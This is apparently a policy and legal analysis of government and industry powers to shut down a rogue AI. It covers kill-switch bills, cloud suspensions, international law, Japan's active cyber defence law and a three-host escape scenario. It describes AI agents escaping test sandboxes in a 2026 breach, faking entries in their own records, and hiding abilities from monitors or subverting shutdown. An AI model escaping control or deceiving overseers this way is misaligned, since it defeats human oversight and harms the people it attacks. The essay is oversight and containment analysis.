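These tests fit established products better than new or secret ones. A model that a company has never released is not offered to anyone, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face breach. A newly released model earned nothing in the previous year, so it might also fall outside the tests, unless the department treats it as the same technology as its predecessor.

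### The off switch

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. No such duty exists now, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The ability to suspend one account could be the most useful of these. The small program that carries out an agent's commands might be on a hijacked server while the developer runs the model. Suspending the account that the program uses would disable the agent without touching the hijacked server or cutting off the model's other users.

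The company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is slow for a rogue AI. Only 12 days passed from when the agents reached the internet on 8 July to when OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI already had an off switch in July but did not use it in time. The bill does not require a company to practise using the switch or to decide who may use it.

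### When the department could order a shutdown

The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
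- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- there is a "loss-of-control scenario".

Loss of control means the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

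This definition has no minimum level of harm, so it arguably covers a coding assistant that pursues an unintended goal by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. Deleting a test might justify restricting one feature but is unlikely to justify a shutdown.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their sandboxes. OpenAI could reply that the run was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office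 of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to that breach, but the bill probably would not have covered it. Congress could close this gap by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment.

A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm compliance to the department. The department must then check that the company has complied, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

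The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, the fines for 25 days of defiance could equal a year's revenue from the model. The department must hold a hearing before it imposes a penalty, but it can order a shutdown without one.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the secretary does not decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

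### Where the American bill stands

The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November and will control the House in the new Congress, so he will be well placed to reintroduce it.

The kill switch bill could still get caught up in a wider argument in Congress about whether federal AI rules should override state laws. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI. Lieu accepts that federal rules could displace weaker state ones but would oppose a bill that stopped states from going further.

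### The British amendment on data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a different kind of shutdown power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with Sobel, according to the group's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

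The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system there. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system at a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that the result was a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

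This threshold is much higher than the American bill's loss-of-control test. The order would also go to the data centre, which could make it more useful when the developer has lost control of the AI altogether.

But the amendment covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. A rogue AI running secretly on a rented server is not available to anyone. A minister might argue that a copy of a popular public model counts, but the amendment does not seem to cover an escaped research model, which would probably worry the government most.

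Data centres that train or run AI would need shutdown equipment and a secure channel to the minister, and would have to hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are an advantage over the American bill. A drill might have revealed beforehand that OpenAI's training run of September 2026 would not stop automatically.

Breaking these requirements would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing this offence or was about to, officials could close the premises or turn off systems themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The amendment provides this route only for direct intervention, so an operator who objected to the original shutdown order would presumably have to seek ordinary judicial review. The minister would also have to report to Parliament within seven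 days of the order and try to arrange a debate in both Houses.

MPs had not considered the amendment by 3 June. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a Commons debate on new clauses on 16 June, but the proposal did not become government policy. In September Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a similar amendment in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea the same month. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere.

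That is a good argument against a shutdown power as protection from a foreign AI service, but it is weaker when the rogue AI is running in a British data centre. Turning off its server might stop an attack, or at least force the AI to move.

The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding AI cyber incidents and preventing their recurrence. That may help with later incidents, but the amendment does not give the government power to end one in progress.

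### The White House accord and order on "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It does not give any agency the power to shut down an AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies should also keep their models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.

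The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions later laws or regulations only as a possibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord gives outsiders no way to make a company act on a warning.

The same day, Trump signed a separate executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order sets the government's preferred wording for official documents. The change in wording does not give officials authority over a server.

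The government does have a less direct power in export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Lieu's office says the department had to do this "awkwardly", because export law was not designed for shutting down an AI. Export controls can make a company withdraw a product, but they are poorly suited to stopping an escaped copy that nobody is exporting.

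### Misuse and false alarms

The American bill lets one cabinet secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other members of the same administration. A president could misuse this power against a company out of favour. This risk is plausible because Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" and the administration had already blocked Anthropic's models once. Lieu's office attributes the block to the models' hacking abilities, but a company facing a shutdown order might not trust the official reason.

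Lieu responds that the government should have "clear authority and process". This is fairly persuasive, because the bill at least requires a finding that an incident has occurred and a report to Congress, and it provides a route to court. These protections would be stronger if a judge had to approve the order within a day or two, with the system staying off in the meantime.

A false alarm could also do a lot of damage. Hospitals or banks might depend on the model, and shutting down a whole data centre would cut off uninvolved customers, as Microsoft's takeover of No-IP's domains did in 2014. The evidence could be misleading too, since some of the agents in the July breach faked entries in their own records.

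The American bill requires the department to consider a graduated response, which could mean slowing a model down, disabling one ability, or moving users to an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. These measures should make mistakes less harmful, but the bill provides no compensation for a company or its customers if the department makes one. The British amendment was better on this point, because the High Court could order compensation after a direct intervention.

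In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Rep. Ted Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars and says it would not slow companies' development of models. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers see the OpenAI incident as evidence against relying on voluntary commitments. Clement-Jones calls the British version a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The headline refers to the criticism that Britain would still depend on foreign technology.

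British ministers' plans may face similar objections. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) criticises a new government clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

### What a cloud company can do without an order

A cloud company usually doesn't need a new law to turn off a customer. Large providers' standard contracts typically forbid using the service to attack other systems, and let the provider immediately suspend an account that poses a serious security risk. Evidence that the server is attacking someone should be enough to suspend the account, and the provider does not have to prove that an AI is responsible.

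The provider also has records that an outside investigator lacks. These normally include the customer's contact and payment details, the internet addresses the customer signs in from, and which machines the customer rents and for how long. The provider can also see how much traffic leaves those machines and where it goes. Unusual spending on specialised chips, combined with connections to known victims, would be a good reason to look more closely.

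But these records may identify the wrong person. A rogue AI could use a stolen identity and payment card, or take over an honest customer's machine, as the agents did at Modal. Some providers rent machines to resellers, so they know the reseller but not the person using the machine.

Providers generally do not inspect what customers store or run. Many customers would leave if they did, and encryption may make it impossible. A provider may therefore know that an account is causing trouble without knowing that a rogue AI is behind it. Suspending the account would still stop that part of the operation, but the provider might then delete the data as a matter of routine and destroy the evidence. Anyone who reports a suspected rogue AI should ask the provider to preserve a copy of the data.

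A provider may have business reasons not to suspend a suspicious account. Wrongly suspending a large customer could lose the provider that customer's business and lead to a contract dispute, while leaving the account running for another day may do the provider no harm. A government order would be most useful in such cases, because it would force a reluctant provider to act and give a cautious one some legal protection.

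### The machines that an order would miss

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to the developer, not the host, so it does not fill this gap. A cloud company that sells access to a covered model might qualify as a covered company, but one that only rents out the server probably would not. If the AI has copied its weights to a rented server, the developer can shut down its own service and fully comply with the order while the copy keeps running.

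The order would still help a little, because the developer must preserve the weights and so could give hosting companies a fingerprint of them. But the bill doesn't require the developer to share a fingerprint or the hosting companies to search for a match.

Lieu acknowledges that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models and calls them "a difficult problem", since the company cannot recall or fix copies that other people have already changed. A Homeland Security order might make the company withdraw the official download, but existing copies would keep working.

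The British amendment would come closer to reaching the machines that run a rogue AI, because its emergency orders would go to data centres. But a hijacked server may belong to a university department or dental practice, which is not a data centre, and the order would not make it any faster to find and contact that owner.

A foreign host may have no staff or property that an American or British official can reach. The American bill lets the department investigate abroad where other law allows, but does not give it power to enforce a shutdown there.

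## When the servers are in another country

A government that can't make a foreign host switch off a rogue AI could break into the server itself, or choose not to stop volunteers who do. Either could start a dispute with the host state, the country where the server is.

International law mainly binds states. If a volunteer in Texas wipes a server in Brazil on their own initiative, they have probably committed a crime in both countries, but the United States has not attacked Brazil. Yamaguchi (2025), in *The Introduction of "Active Cyber Defence" and Its Assessment under International Law*, a commentary for the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, likewise writes that hacking by criminal gangs and activists does not in itself violate another country's sovereignty if no state is behind it. International law therefore gives a volunteer neither permission nor a defence, but it limits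 what their government may do about the server and determines when that government is responsible for what the volunteer did.

### Sovereignty

A state has authority over its territory, including the computers there. Governments broadly agree that this principle applies online, but they disagree about what it forbids. *The Present and Future of the Korean Government's Position on International Law in Cyberspace* (Shin, 2025) counts 33 states, the European Union and the African Union that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by July 2025.

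Britain takes the most permissive view. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a separate rule against cyber operations. On this view, an operation is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercive interference in a state's affairs. Deleting an AI from a private company's server abroad would therefore probably be lawful.

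Most other governments that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a binding rule, but they disagree about when an operation breaks it. According to Yamaguchi, Germany and Canada don't count operations with negligible effects as violations. The African Union rejects any minimum threshold for effects, and China counts unauthorised entry into a network on its territory as a violation. An operation that deleted an AI and left the rest of the server working might therefore be lawful under Germany's position but unlawful under China's. In a later paper, *Criteria for Assessing Violations of Sovereignty by Cross-Border Cyber Operations* (2026), Yamaguchi suggests judging each type of operation separately instead of choosing between the two tests.

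The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers for NATO's cyber defence centre, also treats sovereignty as a rule. The manual isn't a treaty, but *Access and Neutralisation Measures and International Law* (Sakai, 2024), a briefing to a Japanese government panel, says its 154 rules largely match the views of Western and many other states. Under the manual, a state can violate another state's sovereignty by causing enough damage there or by taking over a function that belongs to the other government, such as policing. One of its examples is a police force that takes control of a botnet's servers in another country without that country's consent. This suggests that police who deleted a rogue AI abroad could violate sovereignty even if they damaged nothing. When the FBI removed PlugX, it avoided this problem by sending the deletion command only to American addresses.

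### What the host state has to do

The host state has duties too. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty, called due diligence, to cyber operations with serious consequences for another state. A host state that knows about such an operation must take feasible steps to stop it, but it does not have to succeed.

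Some governments doubt that the duty of due diligence binds them in cyberspace, and a UN expert group listed a similar commitment in 2015 only as a voluntary norm. If the duty does bind them, it fits a rogue AI quite well, because it applies even when no state is behind the attack. A host state could be in breach if it received the server's address and good evidence of serious harm but did nothing.

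Volunteers can therefore help lawfully by tracing the server and giving their evidence to their own government. That government can then notify the host state, which can no longer claim that it didn't know about the server.

### Countermeasures

If a host state breaches its duty, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that are permitted because they respond to another state's breach of international law. The main rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Courts and governments treat much of the articles' content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

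Under articles 49 to 53, the injured state must first call on the other state to meet its obligation. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent. The countermeasure must be proportionate, involve no force, and be reversible as far as possible. It must stop when the breach stops.

Only states may take countermeasures, so neither Hugging Face nor a group of volunteers could have claimed this right in July 2026. A government could use a private company to carry out a countermeasure, but the act would then count as the government's.

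The main obstacle to using countermeasures in the case of a rogue AI is that they require a breach by a state. An AI that escaped from a private laboratory is not acting for any government, and a host state that doesn't know the AI is there has done nothing wrong. The injured state would have to show that the host state knew and failed to act. If it is wrong, for example because the host state's police were already preparing to seize the server, its countermeasure might itself be a breach.

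### Necessity

In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After other measures failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Liberia had done nothing wrong, and no state protested. The International Law Commission cites the bombing in its commentary on necessity, the plea that a state had to break an obligation in order to protect itself from a serious danger.

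Suppose an AI on a rented server in one country is attacking another country's electricity grid. The plea of necessity probably fits a rogue AI better than any other doctrine because, unlike a countermeasure, it does not need a wrongdoer. It excuses a state for breaching an obligation to what *Necessity in International Law* (Manton, 2016) calls a "less imperilled State", but article 25 sets strict conditions.

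First, the threatened state must be protecting **an essential interest**. Yamaguchi counts among these interests the safety of the population and the basic functioning of the state, which depend on critical infrastructure, so the grid should qualify, but the source code that the agents took from Hugging Face would not.

There must also be **a grave and imminent peril**. The Dutch government considers mere inconvenience insufficient, and its examples of such a peril include an attack that cuts off all access to the internet or severely shocks the financial markets. Germany and the Czech Republic would count the loss of critical infrastructure even without physical damage. An AI that is already switching off substations clearly meets this condition.

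A harder case is an AI that has broken into the grid's control system and is waiting. A peril can be imminent before any damage starts, but Yamaguchi cites research concluding that malware in critical infrastructure is not an imminent peril if nobody knows what would trigger it or what it would do. Investigators may not know either of these things about a rogue AI. They would need evidence of its plans, for example from its messages, but this evidence may be unreliable, since the agents in the July breach faked some of their records.

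Breaking into the server must be **the only way** to protect the interest, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. According to the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. The threatened state would have to explain why it could not disconnect the control system from the internet, call the hosting company, or ask the host state's police to act. If the company could suspend the account within an hour, the plea would fail unless the grid could not wait that long. Other copies of the AI could also weaken the plea, because deleting one copy might not protect the grid at all.

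The operation must not **seriously impair an essential interest of the host state**. Deleting files from a rented server would rarely do this, but disabling the physical machine could if a hospital also used it. When US Cyber Command disrupted the Islamic State group's online propaganda, some of the group's data was on the same servers as civilians' data. Yamaguchi reports that to get approval, the planners had to show they could attack only the group's data.

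Finally, a state cannot plead necessity if **it contributed to the situation**. Under the commentary, the contribution must be substantial rather than incidental. A government whose own military laboratory lost control of the AI would almost certainly fail this test. If the AI escaped from a private company, the government would not automatically be responsible for the company's failure, but other countries would ask whether officials had ignored warnings. The United States would have had more difficulty than Japan in pleading necessity to justify action against OpenAI's agents. Yamaguchi adds that a victim who had not fixed a well-known security flaw would also have a weak case.

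Necessity could justify an operation against an AI that was about to cause a disaster, but not one against an AI that was stealing data or merely seemed dangerous. Under article 27, a state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage. Governments have mentioned necessity cautiously because a state could easily exaggerate a danger. When Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning a dam project with Slovakia, the International Court of Justice held in 1997 that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions are met.

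Only a state can plead necessity under article 25. A volunteer on trial for wiping a foreign server would have to rely on whatever necessity defence is available under the criminal law of the country trying the case.

### When a private attack becomes a government's

Under article 8 of the Commission's articles, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The threshold for control is high. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but held that this support did not make it responsible for all their abuses. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses were committed.

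Instructions are easier to prove. A company in the US programme of August 2026 needs written approval and directions for each operation, so a foreign government could fairly easily attribute the operation to the United States. A minister who posts a server's address and asks the public to flood it with traffic, as Ukraine's did with Russian websites, comes close to giving instructions, but one who only says that "somebody should do something" probably does not.

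Under Article 11, conduct becomes a state's own act afterwards to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. The standard example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the militants' original attack to Iran, but held that Iran became responsible for the occupation once its leaders had endorsed it and decided to continue it. The Commission distinguishes adopting conduct from merely approving of it. Congratulating volunteers on deleting a rogue AI would therefore not necessarily make the deletion the government's act, but it would be unwise while the host state was still deciding whom to blame.

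A government that stays silent does not adopt the attack as its own, but it may breach its duty of due diligence. If the government knows that volunteers on its territory are causing serious harm to servers abroad and does nothing, the host state could take countermeasures against it. It would then be in the same position as a state that knowingly hosts a rogue AI. It could reduce this risk by publicly telling the volunteers to stop, investigating them, and offering the host state its evidence about the AI.

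### Japan's Active Cyberdefence law

Japan has given its police and armed forces the power to break into foreign servers in peacetime. Parliament passed two laws on 16 May 2025, one mainly about information and oversight and the other amending the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces. One reason the government included foreign servers is that 99.4% of the attack-related traffic police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, according to *On the Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act and Its Companion Act* (Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, 2025).

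Only police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may use the new power. They must have found traffic from an actual or suspected cyberattack and urgently need to act because it could otherwise cause serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the server's administrator to deal with the problem, or do it themselves. If they do it themselves, they log in remotely, perhaps through the same weakness the attacker used, and check which programs are running. They can then stop or delete the malicious ones, or change the settings to lock the attacker out.

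The officers do not need a court warrant. The blogger Jxck (2026), in *What "Active Cyber Defence" Is and Is Not*, compares this to the existing police power to enter a house without permission when they hear someone screaming inside. The officers do need advance approval from an independent commission, whose chair and four members the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of parliament. If there is no time to get approval, they can act first and must notify the commission promptly afterwards. The commission can then make recommendations, which is a fairly weak remedy for a foreign company whose server the police have already damaged.

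If a server may be abroad, only officers of the national agency can act against it, and they must first consult the foreign minister, who checks whether international law allows the operation. In an emergency, they can act without the commission's approval, but they must still consult the minister. This makes sense because a mistake abroad could quickly become a diplomatic problem.

The Self-Defense Forces have a narrower role. The prime minister can order them to act with the police against a highly organised and planned attack from abroad on important computers, if their special skills or information are indispensable. The government has in mind attacks with a foreign state behind them.

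Japan justifies acting abroad mainly on the ground of necessity. The National Cybersecurity Office says that if an operation would violate sovereignty, Japan will rely on necessity or a similar doctrine and stay within what international law permits. An expert panel had recommended necessity over countermeasures because Japan would not have to prove an earlier breach by the other state. The government told parliament that it does not expect operations to cause physical damage or stop a server from working normally. Under the German and Canadian view, such an operation might not violate sovereignty.

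The police power appears to cover a rogue AI, because it depends on the traffic and the danger, not on who is behind them. The military power applies less clearly, because it requires an attack by someone outside Japan, and an AI that escaped by accident may have no such person behind it. Neither power extends to volunteers or companies. Jxck notes that Japan left its law against unauthorised access unchanged, so a private party who took the same action against a server would still commit a crime.

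According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the commission dates from 1 April 2026 and the power to enter servers from 1 October. The government's power to collect communications data, which should help it find attackers' servers, does not have to take effect until 23 November 2027. Until it does, the police can disable a server but lack the main new tool for finding it.

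Within weeks, the internet company GMO asked the government to use the new power. Hackers had broken into its service that rents servers to currency traders, possibly affecting up to 26,739 servers, and demanded money. Stan (2026) reports in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* that GMO refused to pay and on 24 October asked the state to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' infrastructure. Jxck points out that the law has no procedure for such requests. A victim reports the crime, and the police decide what to do.

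On 28 October GMO confirmed that a website where the attackers had apparently published a customer's data was offline. *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026) says that GMO had been working with other companies on the problem, but doesn't say who removed the site. According to News On Japan's *Japan Blocks Websites Leaking GMO Personal Data*, it emerged the next day that the government had asked telecoms companies to block sites with the stolen data. Neither taking down a site nor blocking it requires anyone to break into a server. It is not publicly known whether the police have also used their new power, but the commission must tell parliament how many operations it has approved.

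### How a strike could escalate

Suppose volunteers in the United States break into a Chinese university's server to delete a rogue AI. The university's staff see an intruder with an American IP address deleting files. They would see the same thing if the intruder were Cyber Command, or a criminal using a hijacked American machine. China regards unauthorised entry as a violation of sovereignty, so its government could have a complaint against the United States as soon as it decided that American officials were responsible.

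Chinese officials might doubt an American denial, because governments do use supposedly independent hackers. Ukraine, for example, denied controlling a group that its own minister had launched. If the United States already had a programme for company cyber operations, Chinese officials would have more reason to suspect that the government was involved. China could lawfully expel diplomats, or take countermeasures if the United States had breached international law. It could also retaliate against American servers without first establishing that doing so was lawful.

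The law sets a much higher threshold for a military response. A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and many governments would decide whether a cyber operation qualifies by comparing its effects with those of a conventional weapon. Deleting an AI from a university server falls far short of an armed attack. But volunteers who shut down a shared machine could accidentally disable a hospital or a power station, and if people died, the host state might not believe it was an accident.

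A government can reduce the danger by telling the host state what it is about to do, or by explaining itself immediately afterwards. Volunteers can't do this convincingly, because an anonymous email claiming that an intrusion is meant to help would look like a trick. A warning sent beforehand might reach the AI, if it can read the university's email. Volunteers also can't know whether their own government is already negotiating with the host state.

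Official statements can also make matters worse. In 2025 Japan's government assured parliament that its operations would not escalate a conflict. But *"Active Cyber Defence" Begins Today* (TV Asahi, 2026) reports that when the new power came into force in October 2026, a senior figure in the administration compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. A foreign government whose server Japan had entered might well remember the comparison better than the assurance. Yamaguchi recommends that Japan test its methods beforehand and publish some of its reasons afterwards, even for operations against foreign state agencies.

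Many of the servers will be in countries that have nothing to do with the attack. Japan's expert panel (2024) noted, in a summary of its first meeting on access and neutralisation, that attribution to a state is uncertain when traffic passes through relays, and that cooperation with the countries hosting the relays is therefore important. Attacking a relay would antagonise a government whose help the investigators need.

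### Prosecution and extradition

A volunteer who attacks a foreign server can face prosecution at home or in the server's country. The Budapest Convention requires its members to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on their territory, and many computer-crime laws also apply beyond it. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person in Manchester who damages a server in Brazil can stand trial in England. Brazil could also ask for their extradition.

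Article 24 of the Convention makes these offences extraditable if the maximum sentence in both countries is at least a year in prison. An attack that impairs a computer meets that threshold in Britain, where the maximum is ten years. A country that refuses to extradite someone only because they are its citizen must refer the case to its own prosecutors if the other country asks.

Courts can still refuse extradition. In 2018 England's High Court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking US government agencies, largely because of the risk to his health, but the judges made clear that he could be prosecuted in England instead. Volunteers are safer at home if their country has no extradition treaty with the country where the server is, though they could be arrested if they later travel to a third country that does extradite there. Their motive might reduce the sentence,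 but it would not normally stop the extradition.

### Police contact points and legal assistance

The formal way to get evidence or enforcement from another country is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its powers. A central authority usually checks the request before sending it to police, prosecutors or a court. A Council of Europe committee found in 2014 that replies typically took six to 24 months. That might be acceptable for a prosecution, but it is too slow to stop an AI that can copy itself in minutes or hours.

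For faster help, article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires each member to have a contact point available 24 hours a day, seven days a week, to give technical advice and help preserve data and locate suspects. Under article 29, one member can ask another to preserve data quickly, before sending the full request for it. The data must then stay available for at least 60 days. If a hosting company was about to delete a suspended account, a preservation request could save the only copy of the AI's logs.

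Preserving data leaves the server running. To shut it down, the host state's police need a power under their own law, or the hosting company has to act under its contract. A call to the contact point can lead to either, and it gives the host state the knowledge its duty of due diligence depends on. The network is for governments, so a volunteer or company has to go through its own police. It doesn't cover countries outside the Convention, such as Russia and China, although other police channels may.

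The process can be much simpler if the server's owner is willing to help. Article 32 lets investigators in one member country access data stored in another without asking the other government, if someone legally entitled to disclose the data consents. The article doesn't cover deletion, so the owner would still have to delete the AI or authorise someone else to do it. A volunteer who speaks the owner's language could help more by phoning the owner than by attacking the server.

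## Who could act against one rogue AI on three hosts, and what could go wrong

Suppose a model escapes by accident from an American developer and sets up three complete copies of itself. The first runs on a server the AI rents from an American cloud company under a stolen identity. The second runs on a hijacked machine at a German university, without the university's knowledge. The third runs on the computers of a willing host in a country that ignores requests from foreign police. The copies exchange messages, but each can work without the others. They are breaking into companies and stealing money and passwords. Nobody has died, and no government is behind the AI.

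No single party is allowed to switch off all three copies. The table shows what each party is allowed to do in early December 2026, how long it would probably take, and whose authority it needs. The times are rough estimates, counted from when the party has good evidence about the right machine. Getting that evidence could easily take longer than any of the times in the table.

| Party | Server rented from a US cloud company | Hijacked German university machine | Willing host's computers |
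|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Warn the company and send it a fingerprint of the model. Hours. No permission needed. | Warn the university, and help remove the AI if it agrees. Hours to days. The university's consent. | Close any accounts the host has with the developer. Minutes. Its own contract. |
| Cloud company | Suspend the account and preserve the data. Minutes to hours. Its contract with the customer. | Block the machine's traffic to its own servers. Minutes. No permission needed. | Block the host's traffic and close its accounts. Minutes. No permission needed beyond its contract. |
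| Court | Order the company to suspend the account. About a day after filing. A US judge, on a victim's claim. | Order a search or seizure. Hours to days. A German judge. | Order American companies to cut off the host's domains. About a day. A US judge. |
| Police | Search or copy the server. Hours to days. A US judge's warrant. | Search or disconnect the machine. Hours to days. The university's consent or German law. | Local police refuse. Japan's could break in to prevent serious harm. Hours in an emergency. Japanese law. |
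| Approved US company | Probably nothing, because the AI is not a foreign group. | Probably nothing, because the university is not a criminal group. | Perhaps wipe the computers, if the host belongs to a criminal group. Days at best. Written federal approval. |
| Official volunteer corps | Help the company if it asks and the corps may serve it. Days. The company's consent. | Help clean the machine if a corps can deploy there. Days. The university's consent. | Nothing on the host's computers. |
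| Unofficial crowd | Report the server. Minutes. No permission needed. | Phone the university. Minutes, if someone answers. No permission needed. | Gather public evidence for the police. Hours to days. No permission needed. |

### The cells that decide the outcome

Action against the rented server depends almost entirely on the cloud company's decision, though a court order helps if the company refuses. If the developer supplies a fingerprint, the company should also search other accounts for it, because an AI that rented one server with a stolen identity may well have rented more.

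Acting against the second copy requires consent from someone at the university with authority over the machine. That person may be hard to reach on a Saturday night and may hesitate because other researchers are using the same cluster. A caller could first ask the university to disconnect the machine from the network and leave it running, rather than shut it down. One person can do this in a few minutes, and it stops the attacks without losing the evidence in the machine's memory.

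If nobody at the university responds, German police can seize the machine with a judge's order, or a prosecutor's if waiting for a judge would put the evidence at risk. No American party has authority over the machine, not even the developer of the model it is running.

Only two cells show a way into the willing host's computers that might be lawful. The US programme for company cyber operations targets foreign criminal groups, but one accomplice may not count as a group, and the programme may not be running yet. Japan's police can act only against an attack that could cause serious harm, and stealing passwords from American companies probably doesn't qualify.

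American police would be in a weak position. Cooper and Chertoff write that when law enforcement disrupts botnets or removes malware, it has usually had a court's authority or worked with foreign partners who act in their own countries. Here the foreign police refuse to help, and an American warrant has no force in the host's country.

The realistic aim is therefore to isolate the third copy rather than delete it. Any company may refuse the host's traffic on its own network, and a US judge can take away domains that American companies manage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a proposed framework for catastrophic incidents, counts an AI as contained if it survives but can no longer operate freely. The framework then requires someone to remove the threat before anyone relaxes the measures, because otherwise the danger returns. If the host state doesn't cooperate,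 the threat might never be removed, and the host could meanwhile use relays to get around many of the blocks.

### Why attribution came first in RAND's exercise

The table assumes that people know an AI is behind the attacks. In an exercise run by RAND, an American policy research institute, the players did not know this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise over two months from spring 2025. The 50 players were current and former officials and policy analysts, in groups of 11 to 14. They played the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security.

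In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

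The players put attribution first because the best responses to different attackers ruled each other out. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States needed to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. It could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first hours would have been difficult to reverse.

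The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The same approach works for the three hosts. Blocking the traffic, preserving the logs and asking the cloud company to suspend the account are sensible whether the attacker is an AI, a gang or a foreign state. Breaking into the third host's computers is sensible only if the people doing it have identified the host correctly.

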